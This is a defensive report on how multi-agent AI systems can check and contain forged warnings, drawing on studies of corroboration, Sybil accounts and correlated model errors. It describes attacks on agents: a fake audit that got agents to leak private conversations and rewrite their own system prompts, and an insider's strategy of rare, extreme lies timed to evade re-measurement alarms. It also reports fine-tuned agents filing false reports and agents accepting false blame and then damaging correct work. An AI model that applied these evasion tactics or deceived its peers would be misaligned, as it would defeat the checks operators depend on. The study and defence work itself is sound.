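An agent that doesn't want to rely on one sender can wait until several peers report the same danger. Suppose five honest peers each examine a message. Each recognizes an attack with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm about a harmless message with probability 0.05. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least *m* of the five report a danger is the sum of C(5, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁵⁻ᵏ for *k* from *m* to 5, where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* peers out of five, and *p* is 0.6 for an attack and 0.05 for a harmless message.

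| Reports required | Real attacks that trigger a response | Harmless messages that trigger a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.003% |

Requiring three reports instead of one removes almost all false alarms, but the group then fails to respond to about a third of real attacks. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise unless false alarms are very harmful.

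The rule weakens quickly if the attacker controls some of the peers. With three reports required, one dishonest peer that always reports a danger raises the rate of false alarms from 0.1% to 1.4%. Two raise it to 14%, and three can trigger a response at any time. Dishonest peers can also stay silent during a real attack, which lowers the response rate from 68% to 48% with one silent peer and to 22% with two. Requiring more reports makes false warnings harder to forge, but it also makes it easier for silent peers to suppress true ones.

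Requiring corroboration also makes agents less likely to believe a correct warning from a single agent, such as the first to discover a new attack. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These groups neglected facts that only one member knew, even though no rule told them to wait for more reports.

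### When peers make the same mistakes

The table assumes that peers make errors independently, which may be false for agents that run on the same model or read the same source. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name.

Checking a warning with several different models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one statement relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%.

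Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes and five count as about two. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

We can get the same correlation in the repository example by assuming that 2% of harmless messages fool all five peers at once, and that the peers err independently on the rest. Each peer still raises false alarms 5% of the time. Requiring three reports instead of one then reduces false alarms from 16% to 2%. If all the errors were independent, it would reduce them from 23% to 0.1%. Other patterns of shared error would give different figures, but how well the rule works depends on how often all the peers are wrong together.

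An attacker can do more damage than these averages suggest, because the 2% figure is for ordinary messages. An attacker who finds one message that fools all five peers can send it whenever a false alarm would be useful. Requiring three reports, or even five, would not stop this attack.

Other studies also find that models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so errors may become more alike as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored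 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

How often models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended mathematics and programming, all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. On multiple-choice questions, they almost never all failed. None of these studies tested whether models recognize attacks on agents. Researchers could test this by showing several models the same malicious and harmless messages and counting how often all of them are wrong.

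Until then, combining different kinds of checks is probably safer than adding more models. In the repository, one agent could read the documentation while a simple program compares it with the previous version and a network monitor looks for connections to unknown addresses. A passage that confuses a language model would not affect the network monitor.

### Three witnesses with one owner

The attacker ran all three witnesses in the fake audit on Microsoft's platform, so they were not independent. The accounts used different wording and staggered their messages to seem unrelated, although one victim heard from all three within eight seconds. That victim replied with a report that named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarized each conversation, and listed times and message counts. A second victim worked through a checklist and disclosed its past interactions. A third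 ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that guide an agent's behaviour. According to Microsoft Research, the humans these agents worked for did not know any of this had happened.

The three messages were no stronger evidence than one. A report is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In the five-peer example, a report is 0.6/0.05 = 12 times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, one report raises the probability of an attack to about 1.2%. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 12³, or 1,728, and raise the probability to about 63%.

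Sybil accounts don't multiply the odds this way. Once the first account has made a claim, the second and third will confirm it whether it is true or false, so their messages add no evidence and the probability that the claim is true stays at 1.2% at best. A victim that treats the three accounts as independent will think it is 63%. One agent on the platform refused because it did not accept many accounts saying the same thing as a credential.

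The agents that complied had tried to be careful, but they let the sender choose which peers they consulted. If an agent instead picks three peers at random from a group of 100 that includes three Sybils, it will pick all three Sybils about once in 160,000 attempts. This protection disappears if the attacker can register thousands of accounts.

The agent should also ask a peer what it saw for itself and where. If the agent asks only whether the peer has heard about the audit, an honest peer that received the same message might truthfully say yes.

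Sources with overlapping knowledge can expose a liar by contradicting it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener made decisions, such as which route to take, based on partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. Newer models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But the other three scouts were honest, and if an attacker had controlled three of the four, the honest scout would have looked like the liar.

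### A check with only one possible answer

Doug and Mira also checked a warning with an unreliable source. An email falsely told them that an impostor had taken over the email and Discord accounts of their owner, Andy. When they asked on Discord, Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator." According to Shapira and colleagues, both agents treated this as definitive proof, although an impostor using the account could have sent the same reply.

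The reply was worthless as evidence because Andy would have sent it if he still had the account, and so would someone who had stolen it. The agents reached the right conclusion because the email happened to be false, but they would have received the same reply if the email had been true.

The agents also had other reasons to doubt the email. Mira noted that it was urgent, appealed to authority and asked the agents to distrust established contacts. Fraudulent messages often have these features, but a real warning from an owner whose accounts had been stolen would have them too. He would be in a hurry, write from an unfamiliar address, say he was the owner, and ask the agents to stop obeying the stolen accounts. Doug and Mira would have rejected his warning for the same reasons and kept taking orders from the thief. Mira listed a real theft as one possible explanation but did not reason it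 through.

The agents needed a check that could either confirm or refute the warning. Andy could have arranged one in advance, for instance by giving them a way to reach a colleague that did not depend on his email or Discord. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often can't contact a trusted third party outside the platforms they are asked to distrust. Where the agents keep the colleague's contact details also matters, because they could rewrite their own memory files, and an attacker might have persuaded them to replace those details before sending the false warning.

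### Looking at the evidence

The release agent could read version 4.2's documentation instead of relying on witnesses. But if the warning is true, reading the malicious passage is dangerous, whether in the documentation or quoted in a warning. Instead of quoting the passage, the reviewer can send a pointer to it that gives the library's name and version, the file, the line numbers and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

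The release agent would then get the file from the library's official source and compare the hash to confirm it was the file the reviewer saw. It could pass the file to a separate checker that has no keys, network connection or way to send messages. The checker would answer only a few fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the passage gives instructions to AI agents and whether it names an outside address. The release agent would see only the answers, not the passage.

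This limits what the passage can do, but a malicious passage could still persuade the checker to answer "no". An ordinary program can't be persuaded. For example, a program could list every web address that appears in version 4.2's documentation but not in version 4.1's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that anyone can rerun such a program without the cooperation of the party it examines, but that it checks only what it was written to check. The address program would not detect an instruction to delete files.

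Attackers can also exploit the check itself. In one case in *Conartist* (2026), an agent opened a link to verify a notification, which was what the attacker wanted. An agent should therefore find the evidence through a route it already trusts instead of following a link in the warning. This doesn't work if the evidence exists only on the attacker's website. The site could show the malicious passage to the reviewer and a harmless page to the release agent, which would make a true warning look false. The hash would show that the two pages differ, but it couldn't recover the first one, so the reviewer would need to keep a copy where other agents can't read it by accident.

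A careless check can confirm a provoked alarm, because a receiver that only looks for the bait phrase will find it. The receiver needs to check whether the text could cause the harm described, such as sending keys to an outside address. Some accusations, like Bob's against Charlie, contain nothing to check. Any agent on the forum could have asked Bob for a file, a time or an action before commenting.

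### Robots that re-measure one another's reports

Checks take time, so agents usually can't check everything, and a dishonest member can exploit this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, studied this in a simulated team of four robots mapping a grid of 36 cells, each with an unknown value. Each robot could take 14 measurements. Nine per robot were enough to cover the grid, leaving each robot five to re-measure cells a neighbour had reported. The robots authenticated their messages, and none could tell different neighbours different things. One robot was compromised and could report false values.

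The team had two alarms. The first went off when a new measurement differed from the reported value by more than a threshold. Measurement noise caused honest robots to exceed this threshold 5% of the time. The second added up a neighbour's discrepancies over time to catch a robot that lied a little in many reports. An attack counted as stealthy if it caused no more than a set number of extra alarms on average.

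A lie about a cell can set off an alarm only if a neighbour measures the same cell. If neighbours re-measure 35% of the insider's reports, the insider can tell about three large lies for each one they catch. A huge lie is no more likely than a large one to raise the first alarm, so the insider gains most by making each lie as big as possible. Anand and Pappas calculate that rare, extreme lies are the most damaging stealthy strategy as long as the chance of a check is below about 89%. Above that, many small lies hidden in the noise do more damage.

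The insider has two other ways to avoid the alarms. If a neighbour has already measured a cell, the insider can see the result and report a value just close enough to it. It can also wait until its neighbours have used up their measurements and then lie freely. It can count their measurements because every entry on the shared map names its author.

Anand and Pappas tested a scripted attack of this kind on two honest teams. One followed fixed rules and the other ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The table shows the error that the insider added to the map, averaged over ten runs.

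| Extra alarms the insider planned for | Added error, fixed-rule team | Added error, language-model team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 59 |
| 1 | 118 | 65 |
| 2 | 278 | 99 |

The language-model team suffered less damage because it re-measured about 60% to 70% of the insider's reports, compared with 37%. It also caught the insider more often than planned, partly because two neighbours sometimes re-measured the same lie.

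But its checking was unpredictable. Given the same instructions, a robot might re-measure anywhere from one to 13 cells in a run. The robots also didn't focus on suspicious values. They checked 68% of the extreme lies and 62% of the honest reports, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger model might do better, but the result suggests an operator should measure how much agents check instead of assuming a prompt will produce the right amount.

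A language model was also a clumsy attacker when it played the insider. It knew how the alarms worked and how many it was allowed to cause. Most of its lies were extreme, which is the best strategy according to the theory, but it told about 12 lies per run and caused at least ten extra alarms regardless of its limit.

Anand and Pappas propose a deadline after which robots can check old reports but not add new ones, so that an insider can't wait until the end to lie without risking a check. Each neighbour would save some checks for this period. If neighbour *j* saves *R* checks and has at most *E* unconfirmed reports to choose from, the chance that a given report gets checked is at least 1 − exp(−Σ*R*/*E*), where the sum is over the insider's neighbours. For example, if two neighbours each save four checks for ten reports, any given report has at least a 55% chance of being checked. The experiments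 didn't include a deadline, so this remedy is untested.

These robots reported measurements, which are easier to verify than most warnings. Still, an insider among software agents would have similar incentives. If its peers check only a third of its warnings, its best strategy is to forge a few that lead to drastic responses and send them when everyone else is busy. The robots' random checks would be a poor defence against this. The repository team could reserve some checking time for the end of the week and use it first on warnings that would stop a release or quarantine another agent.

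### When the checker is another agent

The release agent may ask an auditor, an agent that specializes in security, to investigate a warning. It then relies on the auditor instead of the original sender. Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Paradox*, found that a more capable auditor can make this arrangement less secure. They tested systems in which worker agents report to a manager, which decides whether to act. The attacker hid a harmful request inside a story from a specialist field, without the technical features of a prompt injection. Over 42,000 trials with 12 manager models, the attack's average success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable. The highest rate was 94.4%.

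Stronger workers were more likely to judge the story legitimate, and they said so with more certainty. The manager took their confidence as a reason to go ahead. In the larger of two analyses, the certainty of the workers' language accounted for 74% of the effect. This kind of statistical analysis can't rule out other differences between strong and weak workers as an explanation. A more direct test would give managers the same report in confident and hesitant versions.

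Safety instructions for the workers did not reliably help. Pairing workers with unequal knowledge of the field worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate from 52.8% to 2.0% with almost no effect on harmless tasks. Presumably each worker rejected some of the stories that fooled the other. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share errors, so two of the best available models might make a worse pair.

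Weak auditors aren't necessarily safer. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) had two coding tools search a set of documents that included one forgery. In Claude Code, the main agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and passed the search to helpers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The system's error rate then depended on its weakest agent, and the system made errors that the main agent avoided when working alone. The agent in charge acts on a judgement it hasn't checked, whether a weak auditor has accepted a forged document or a strong one has found a convincing explanation for a suspicious request.

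Neither study tested false warnings. In *The Capability Paradox*, the manager approved something harmful, whereas a false warning would make it take a harmful precaution. But a capable auditor that finds a good explanation for a suspicious request might also find one for a well-written false alarm, and report it just as confidently. The release agent can reduce this risk by asking the auditor for facts instead of a verdict. If the auditor names the line in the documentation and the address that would receive the keys, a simple program can confirm that both are there without relying on the auditor's confidence.

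## Which limits on senders and responses contain the damage?

Limiting what a warning can make an agent do contains the most damage. If a warning can cause only a short pause, a forged one can do no more than that, however many agents believe it. Limits on senders, such as rate limits and penalties for false reports, work against accounts that send many false warnings, but they don't stop a single warning from a hijacked honest agent. Researchers have tested several of these limits on AI agents, but mostly against attacks other than forged warnings, and nobody seems to have tested the limits together.

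### Small steps that expire

When an impostor accused a stranger of a serious act, the agent Ash went straight to emailing everyone it knew. An agent with smaller steps available could have responded to the accusation in a more limited way. For the release agent in the code repository, the steps might look like this.

| Step | What the release agent does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Checks the evidence while work continues | When the check finishes |
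| Hold one action | Delays this release and nothing else | After two hours |
| Suspend one permission | Stops the writer from adding code to releases | After a day |
| Quarantine | Cuts the writer off from messages, tools and shared work | When a person decides |

A peer's unsupported claim might be enough for the first two steps. The third should require evidence confirmed by the release agent, and the fourth should require a person's decision.

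Some systems already respond in steps, though to rule violations rather than to peers' warnings. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a monitor for agents on supercomputers that first slows an agent down, then cuts it off from shared storage, suspends its job, and finally ends the job and cancels its credentials. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every anomaly. The agent loses permission to change things after two anomalies in a row (a score of 0.39), and all its permissions after three (0.27).

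The score recovers slowly. Each normal action closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so an agent needs 79 normal actions to make up for one false alarm. An attacker could exploit this slow recovery, because AgentCap also counts a blocked request as an anomaly. If planted text got an agent to attempt three forbidden actions, AgentCap would block all three, but the attempts would shut the agent out. Suresh and Gao do not report testing this attack.

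Automatic expiry limits the harm from a forged warning, but it also cuts short the protection from a true one. If the two-hour hold on version 4.2 ends before anyone has looked at it, a release that steals keys goes out. If the hold lasts until someone looks, an attacker can stop the project for a whole weekend. The operator has to choose between these errors in advance, and the better choice depends on what the release could damage. Either way, a second hold on the same release should require new evidence, because otherwise the attacker can renew the first one every two hours.

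Quarantine belongs at the end of the list. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of agents' models to detect which agents were compromised, then compared isolating a flagged agent with correcting it. Correction kept the agent working but pushed its internal activity back towards the normal pattern, more strongly the further it had strayed. On questions that five specialized agents answered together, the group produced a final answer, right or wrong, 98% of the time with correction and 68% with isolation. Attacks succeeded 5% and 15% of the time, respectively. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. *INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces agents that attack but only corrects the replies of those they have infected.

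### Letting the accused agent answer

An accused agent may know something that clears it, so a fair procedure would include questioning it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting an agent's condition, with states that include "sandboxed", "under review" and "quarantined". Peers can report what they have seen, but only the agent itself, a guardrail or an operator can set one of these states. A separate coordinator can compare an alert with other signals and question the accused agent before deciding.

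This would have kept Bob's accusation from directly shutting out Charlie, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who baits the guardrail. The draft also defines "under review" as suspended, so even opening a review stops the agent's work. To avoid that, an operator would need a state in which the agent keeps working while someone investigates.

An accused agent's answer may be poor evidence, because a compromised agent can deny everything and an honest one may confess. When Mao and colleagues falsely blamed agents' finished work for a later failure, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least part of the blame in 4% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41% and Qwen 3.5 9B in 69%. Accusations of disloyalty might get different answers, but a coordinator that treated confessions as proof would punish some innocent agents. It would do better to ask which files the agent opened and which addresses it contacted, then compare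 the answers with the logs.

### Asking a person before costly steps

Mao and colleagues also tested limits that apply after an agent has accepted a false claim. One was an instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Another was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked deletions, rollbacks and similar actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. A third was the same gate, switched on only when the agent seemed to be giving in or ignoring evidence. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four agent programs.

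| Limit | Accepted at least part of the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% |
| Instruction to find evidence | 17% | 13% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23% | 12% |
| Gate that switches on when needed | 19% | 11% |

The always-on gate is the most relevant to false warnings. More agents believed the accusation with the gate than with the instruction, but slightly fewer did damage. This is the best evidence that limiting actions can contain the damage from a false claim even after agents believe it.

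Every accusation in the experiment was false, so it did not measure how much the gates hinder the response to a true one. An agent that had broken something would have to wait for confirmation before undoing it. Confirmation should be reserved for steps that are hard to reverse, such as quarantining the writer, and not required for a two-hour hold. This would also make it harder for an attacker to flood people with requests.

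### Warnings that can stop but not start

If a warning could make an agent avoid something but never install, run or disclose anything, an attacker would have much less to gain. Under this rule, the reviewer's message could make the release agent hold version 4.2 but not install version 4.1, however reasonable the advice sounded. The rule would also have blocked the fake audit on Microsoft Research's platform.

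Jing and colleagues say that, as a general principle, a peer's message should have limited influence on an agent and should not control its actions without verification. In AgentCap, agents can exchange any information, but each action still requires a permission that the receiving agent itself holds. The system also checks where sensitive details came from, and it refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document that an outsider could have written. No attack succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-5.4 on two standard tests of prompt injection, each run once.

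A check on sources might still allow the forged warning's downgrade. The project used version 4.1 until recently, so its own records include that version number, and an operator may well have marked those records as trusted. The rule therefore has to treat going back to an old version as an installation, even though it seems safe.

The rule is harder to defend when a true warning calls for an urgent patch. Suppose customers are running version 4.2 of the library, attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it, and the developers have just published version 4.3 to fix it. The reviewer reports this correctly. The release agent can stop shipping 4.2 and turn off the affected feature, but it can't install 4.3 based only on the reviewer's report, so customers stay exposed if turning off the feature isn't enough.

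Agents need to get fixes through a separate route that no warning can alter. An operator could record in advance where the library's developers publish releases and which key they use to sign them. The warning would then prompt the release agent to look there immediately, but couldn't change where it looks. The agent would check the signature, run the project's tests on an isolated copy and ask a person to approve the update. If this takes three hours and obeying the reviewer would have taken ten minutes, customers are exposed for almost three extra hours. In return, an attacker who forges a warning can only make the agent look sooner at releases the developers really published.

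That still includes version 4.1, which also has a valid signature. The route should therefore allow moves only to newer versions unless a person approves a return to an older one. This can slow recovery, because going back is often the quickest way to fix a problem. The route also becomes a more attractive target, because an attacker who steals the developers' signing key no longer needs a false warning.

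Attackers can still stop work under the rule, but an attack that would have planted a security hole causes a delay instead. That is a large improvement for most projects, but not for one whose job is to protect something.

### Limits on how often agents can warn

A rate limit caps the number of false warnings that one account can send. In the earlier model of a warning channel, acting on every warning was worth 170 a week with no forgeries. If each account can send two warnings a week, an attacker with one account can reduce that value to 150, and an attacker with ten accounts can reduce it to −30. A per-account limit therefore depends on controlling who can open accounts.

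Microsoft Research's platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, took tools away from agents with low scores, and capped every agent's tool use. These limits did not prevent the pile-on against Charlie. The delay applied to each agent separately, so even if it covered comments, the 42 agents involved could together write 84 an hour. The delay also did not slow Alice, who never posted. The scores came from votes, which went against the agent that objected.

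Microsoft Research now recommends limiting how many times agents can pass a message along, adding friction for posts that spread quickly, and requiring agents to state a reason before acting. These measures suit the attack better because they apply to the claim instead of the speaker. For example, a forum could freeze an accusation after 20 comments until someone supplied a file or a log entry. Microsoft Research did not test these measures. The effect of the original limits is also unknown, because it had no version of the platform without them, and the pile-on might have been larger if they had been absent.

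Rate limits can also block a true warning. An agent that posted something routine at noon could not warn anyone until 12:30, too late to stop an attack as fast as the relay game. An exemption for emergencies would let honest agents send warnings in time, but attackers could use it too. It may be safer to let agents send as many warnings as they like but limit how much disruption each agent can cause. For example, one agent's reports might hold one release a day, with any further reports going to a person.

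### Penalties for false reports

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied false reports among competing agents. The agents marketed products on social media in one simulation, ran rival chatbot services in another and fished a shared lake in the third. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and the platform could permanently remove an agent. Half the agents were bad, either because they were instructed to win aggressively or because they ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. In two of the simulations, the fine-tuned agents began filing false reports against competitors, although nothing in their training concerned reporting.

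When any report led to removal, those two simulations lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt compared this rule with four others across 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Their score is higher when a rule removes more bad agents for each good one, and a score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Rule | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
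| Check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove agents whose reports fail | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight reports by the sender's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose correct report the small checking model had rejected. Growing penalties never gave the highest peak, but they were first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Growing penalties are probably the better choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect.

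Under that rule, a sender with *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones has the weight

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets how harsh the penalty is. A new agent has a weight of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With *k* = 3, one false report cuts the weight to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it needs 18. Without the extra penalties, two confirmed reports would make up for one false one, so an attacker could mix true and false reports and keep some influence indefinitely.

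Penalties this steep may discourage honest reporters. Even when receivers check every warning, an agent that loses half its influence for one wrong report would learn not to report weak suspicions. A platform could reduce this problem by letting agents mark a report as a suspicion and penalizing them only when they claim more certainty than their evidence supports.

Reputation also depends on finding out who was right. *MiniRep* (2026) points out that older reputation systems assume that honest behaviour eventually produces visibly good outcomes. Honest warnings often don't, because if the release agent avoids version 4.2 and no keys go missing, the outcome looks the same whether the warning was true or false. Reputation scores will mean little unless someone investigates afterwards whether the warnings were true.

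The attacker may also lose nothing. In the case of Charlie, any penalty would have fallen on Bob. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a less direct route, in which an attacker plants instructions in a little-trusted agent's output and waits for a highly trusted agent to use it. An attacker could even aim to get the reviewer penalized. Tricking the reviewer into two false reports reduces its weight from 2/3 to 1/6, and its next true warning may then not trigger a check.

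### Scoring messages by a model's attention

A system can judge each message as it arrives, instead of judging senders by their past reports. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced A-Trust, which does this using a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences what the model produces next. The paper reports that untrustworthy messages tend to draw more attention than ordinary ones, and that different faults draw it in different parts of the model.

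A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message and its context. The system calculates the average attention each of the model's 32 attention heads (parallel components that weigh the text differently) gives to the message. Six simple statistical classifiers use these 32 numbers to estimate the chance that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate is above its threshold, the system withholds the message. Borderline cases of falsehood go to another model with access to Google Search.

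He et al. tested groups of four agents with one, two or three of them compromised. The table shows results for physics questions. The last two columns cover an attack that alters messages to make the group refuse to answer.

| Compromised agents | Attack messages caught, four attacks | Messages flagged on correctly answered questions | Attack success without A-Trust | With A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
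| One | 81% to 88% | 9.6% | 95% | 24% |
| Two | 78% to 86% | 12.4% | 96% | 26% |
| Three | 76% to 84% | 14.8% | 97% | 28% |

A-Trust still worked well when most of the group was compromised. It improved the group's answers less against the other three attacks, which introduced errors. With one compromised agent, the group got 47% to 49% of questions wrong with A-Trust and 64% to 75% wrong without it, compared with 40% when there was no attack.

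The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were flagged. He and colleagues report that this caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones, but they checked for removals of honest agents only in runs without an attack. In the attack that alters messages, the agent counted as malicious is an honest one whose messages someone has changed in transit, so the system removed an honest agent every time. This stopped the attack, but it also gives anyone who can tamper with an agent's messages a reliable way to get it expelled. Signing messages would prevent this.

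A-Trust would probably be less useful against a forged warning. A good forgery is fluent, relevant and logical, so only the test for falsehood, the weakest of the six, could catch it. At its single threshold, that test caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. A web search also can't verify what the reviewer saw this morning, and an attacker who needs only one well-timed warning will never come near the 80% limit.

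Chu found that most published tests of agent security don't report how often a defence flags legitimate behaviour, and notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags legitimate behaviour 40% of the time. Ye and Steinhardt do report this, as do Xu and colleagues, whose detector wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents. An older detector, G-Safeguard, wrongly flagged 20% to 26%, and 45% to 50% when agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds. Even at a 5% error rate, an honest agent checked 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a small correction, but not if it leads to the agent's removal.

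### One forged warning against all the limits

Suppose the repository uses all of these limits, and an attacker manipulates the real reviewer into posting the forged warning about version 4.2 on the day of a major launch. None of the limits on the sender stops the warning, because it has a valid signature, it is the reviewer's first that day and so falls within the rate limit, and the reviewer's good record counts in its favour.

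The release agent accepts the warning and places a two-hour hold on the launch. It does not install version 4.1, because a warning can't trigger an installation and the route for fixes requires a person's approval to return to an older version. The writer keeps working while the release agent asks the writer what it read and compares the answer with the logs. The check finds no malicious passage in the documentation. Either a person lifts the hold or it expires, and version 4.2 ships that afternoon.

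The attacker has still gained something. In the earlier example, holding a release on launch day caused a loss of 200. If that was for a full day and the loss grows steadily with time, a two-hour hold causes a loss of about 17, which is more than the loss from an ordinary false alarm. The team has also spent part of its busiest day on an investigation. The reviewer has a false report on its record, so its next warning will carry less weight, which may have been the attacker's aim. If the operator restores the reviewer's standing because it was manipulated, a dishonest agent could excuse its own false reports by claiming that it was manipulated too.

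A second hijacked peer could try again an hour later. Without new evidence, its warning can't extend the hold, so the warning goes to a person, who now has two trusted agents reporting the same danger and a launch waiting. That person can still wrongly approve the return to version 4.1. If customers are already running 4.1, the attacker needs only the delay.
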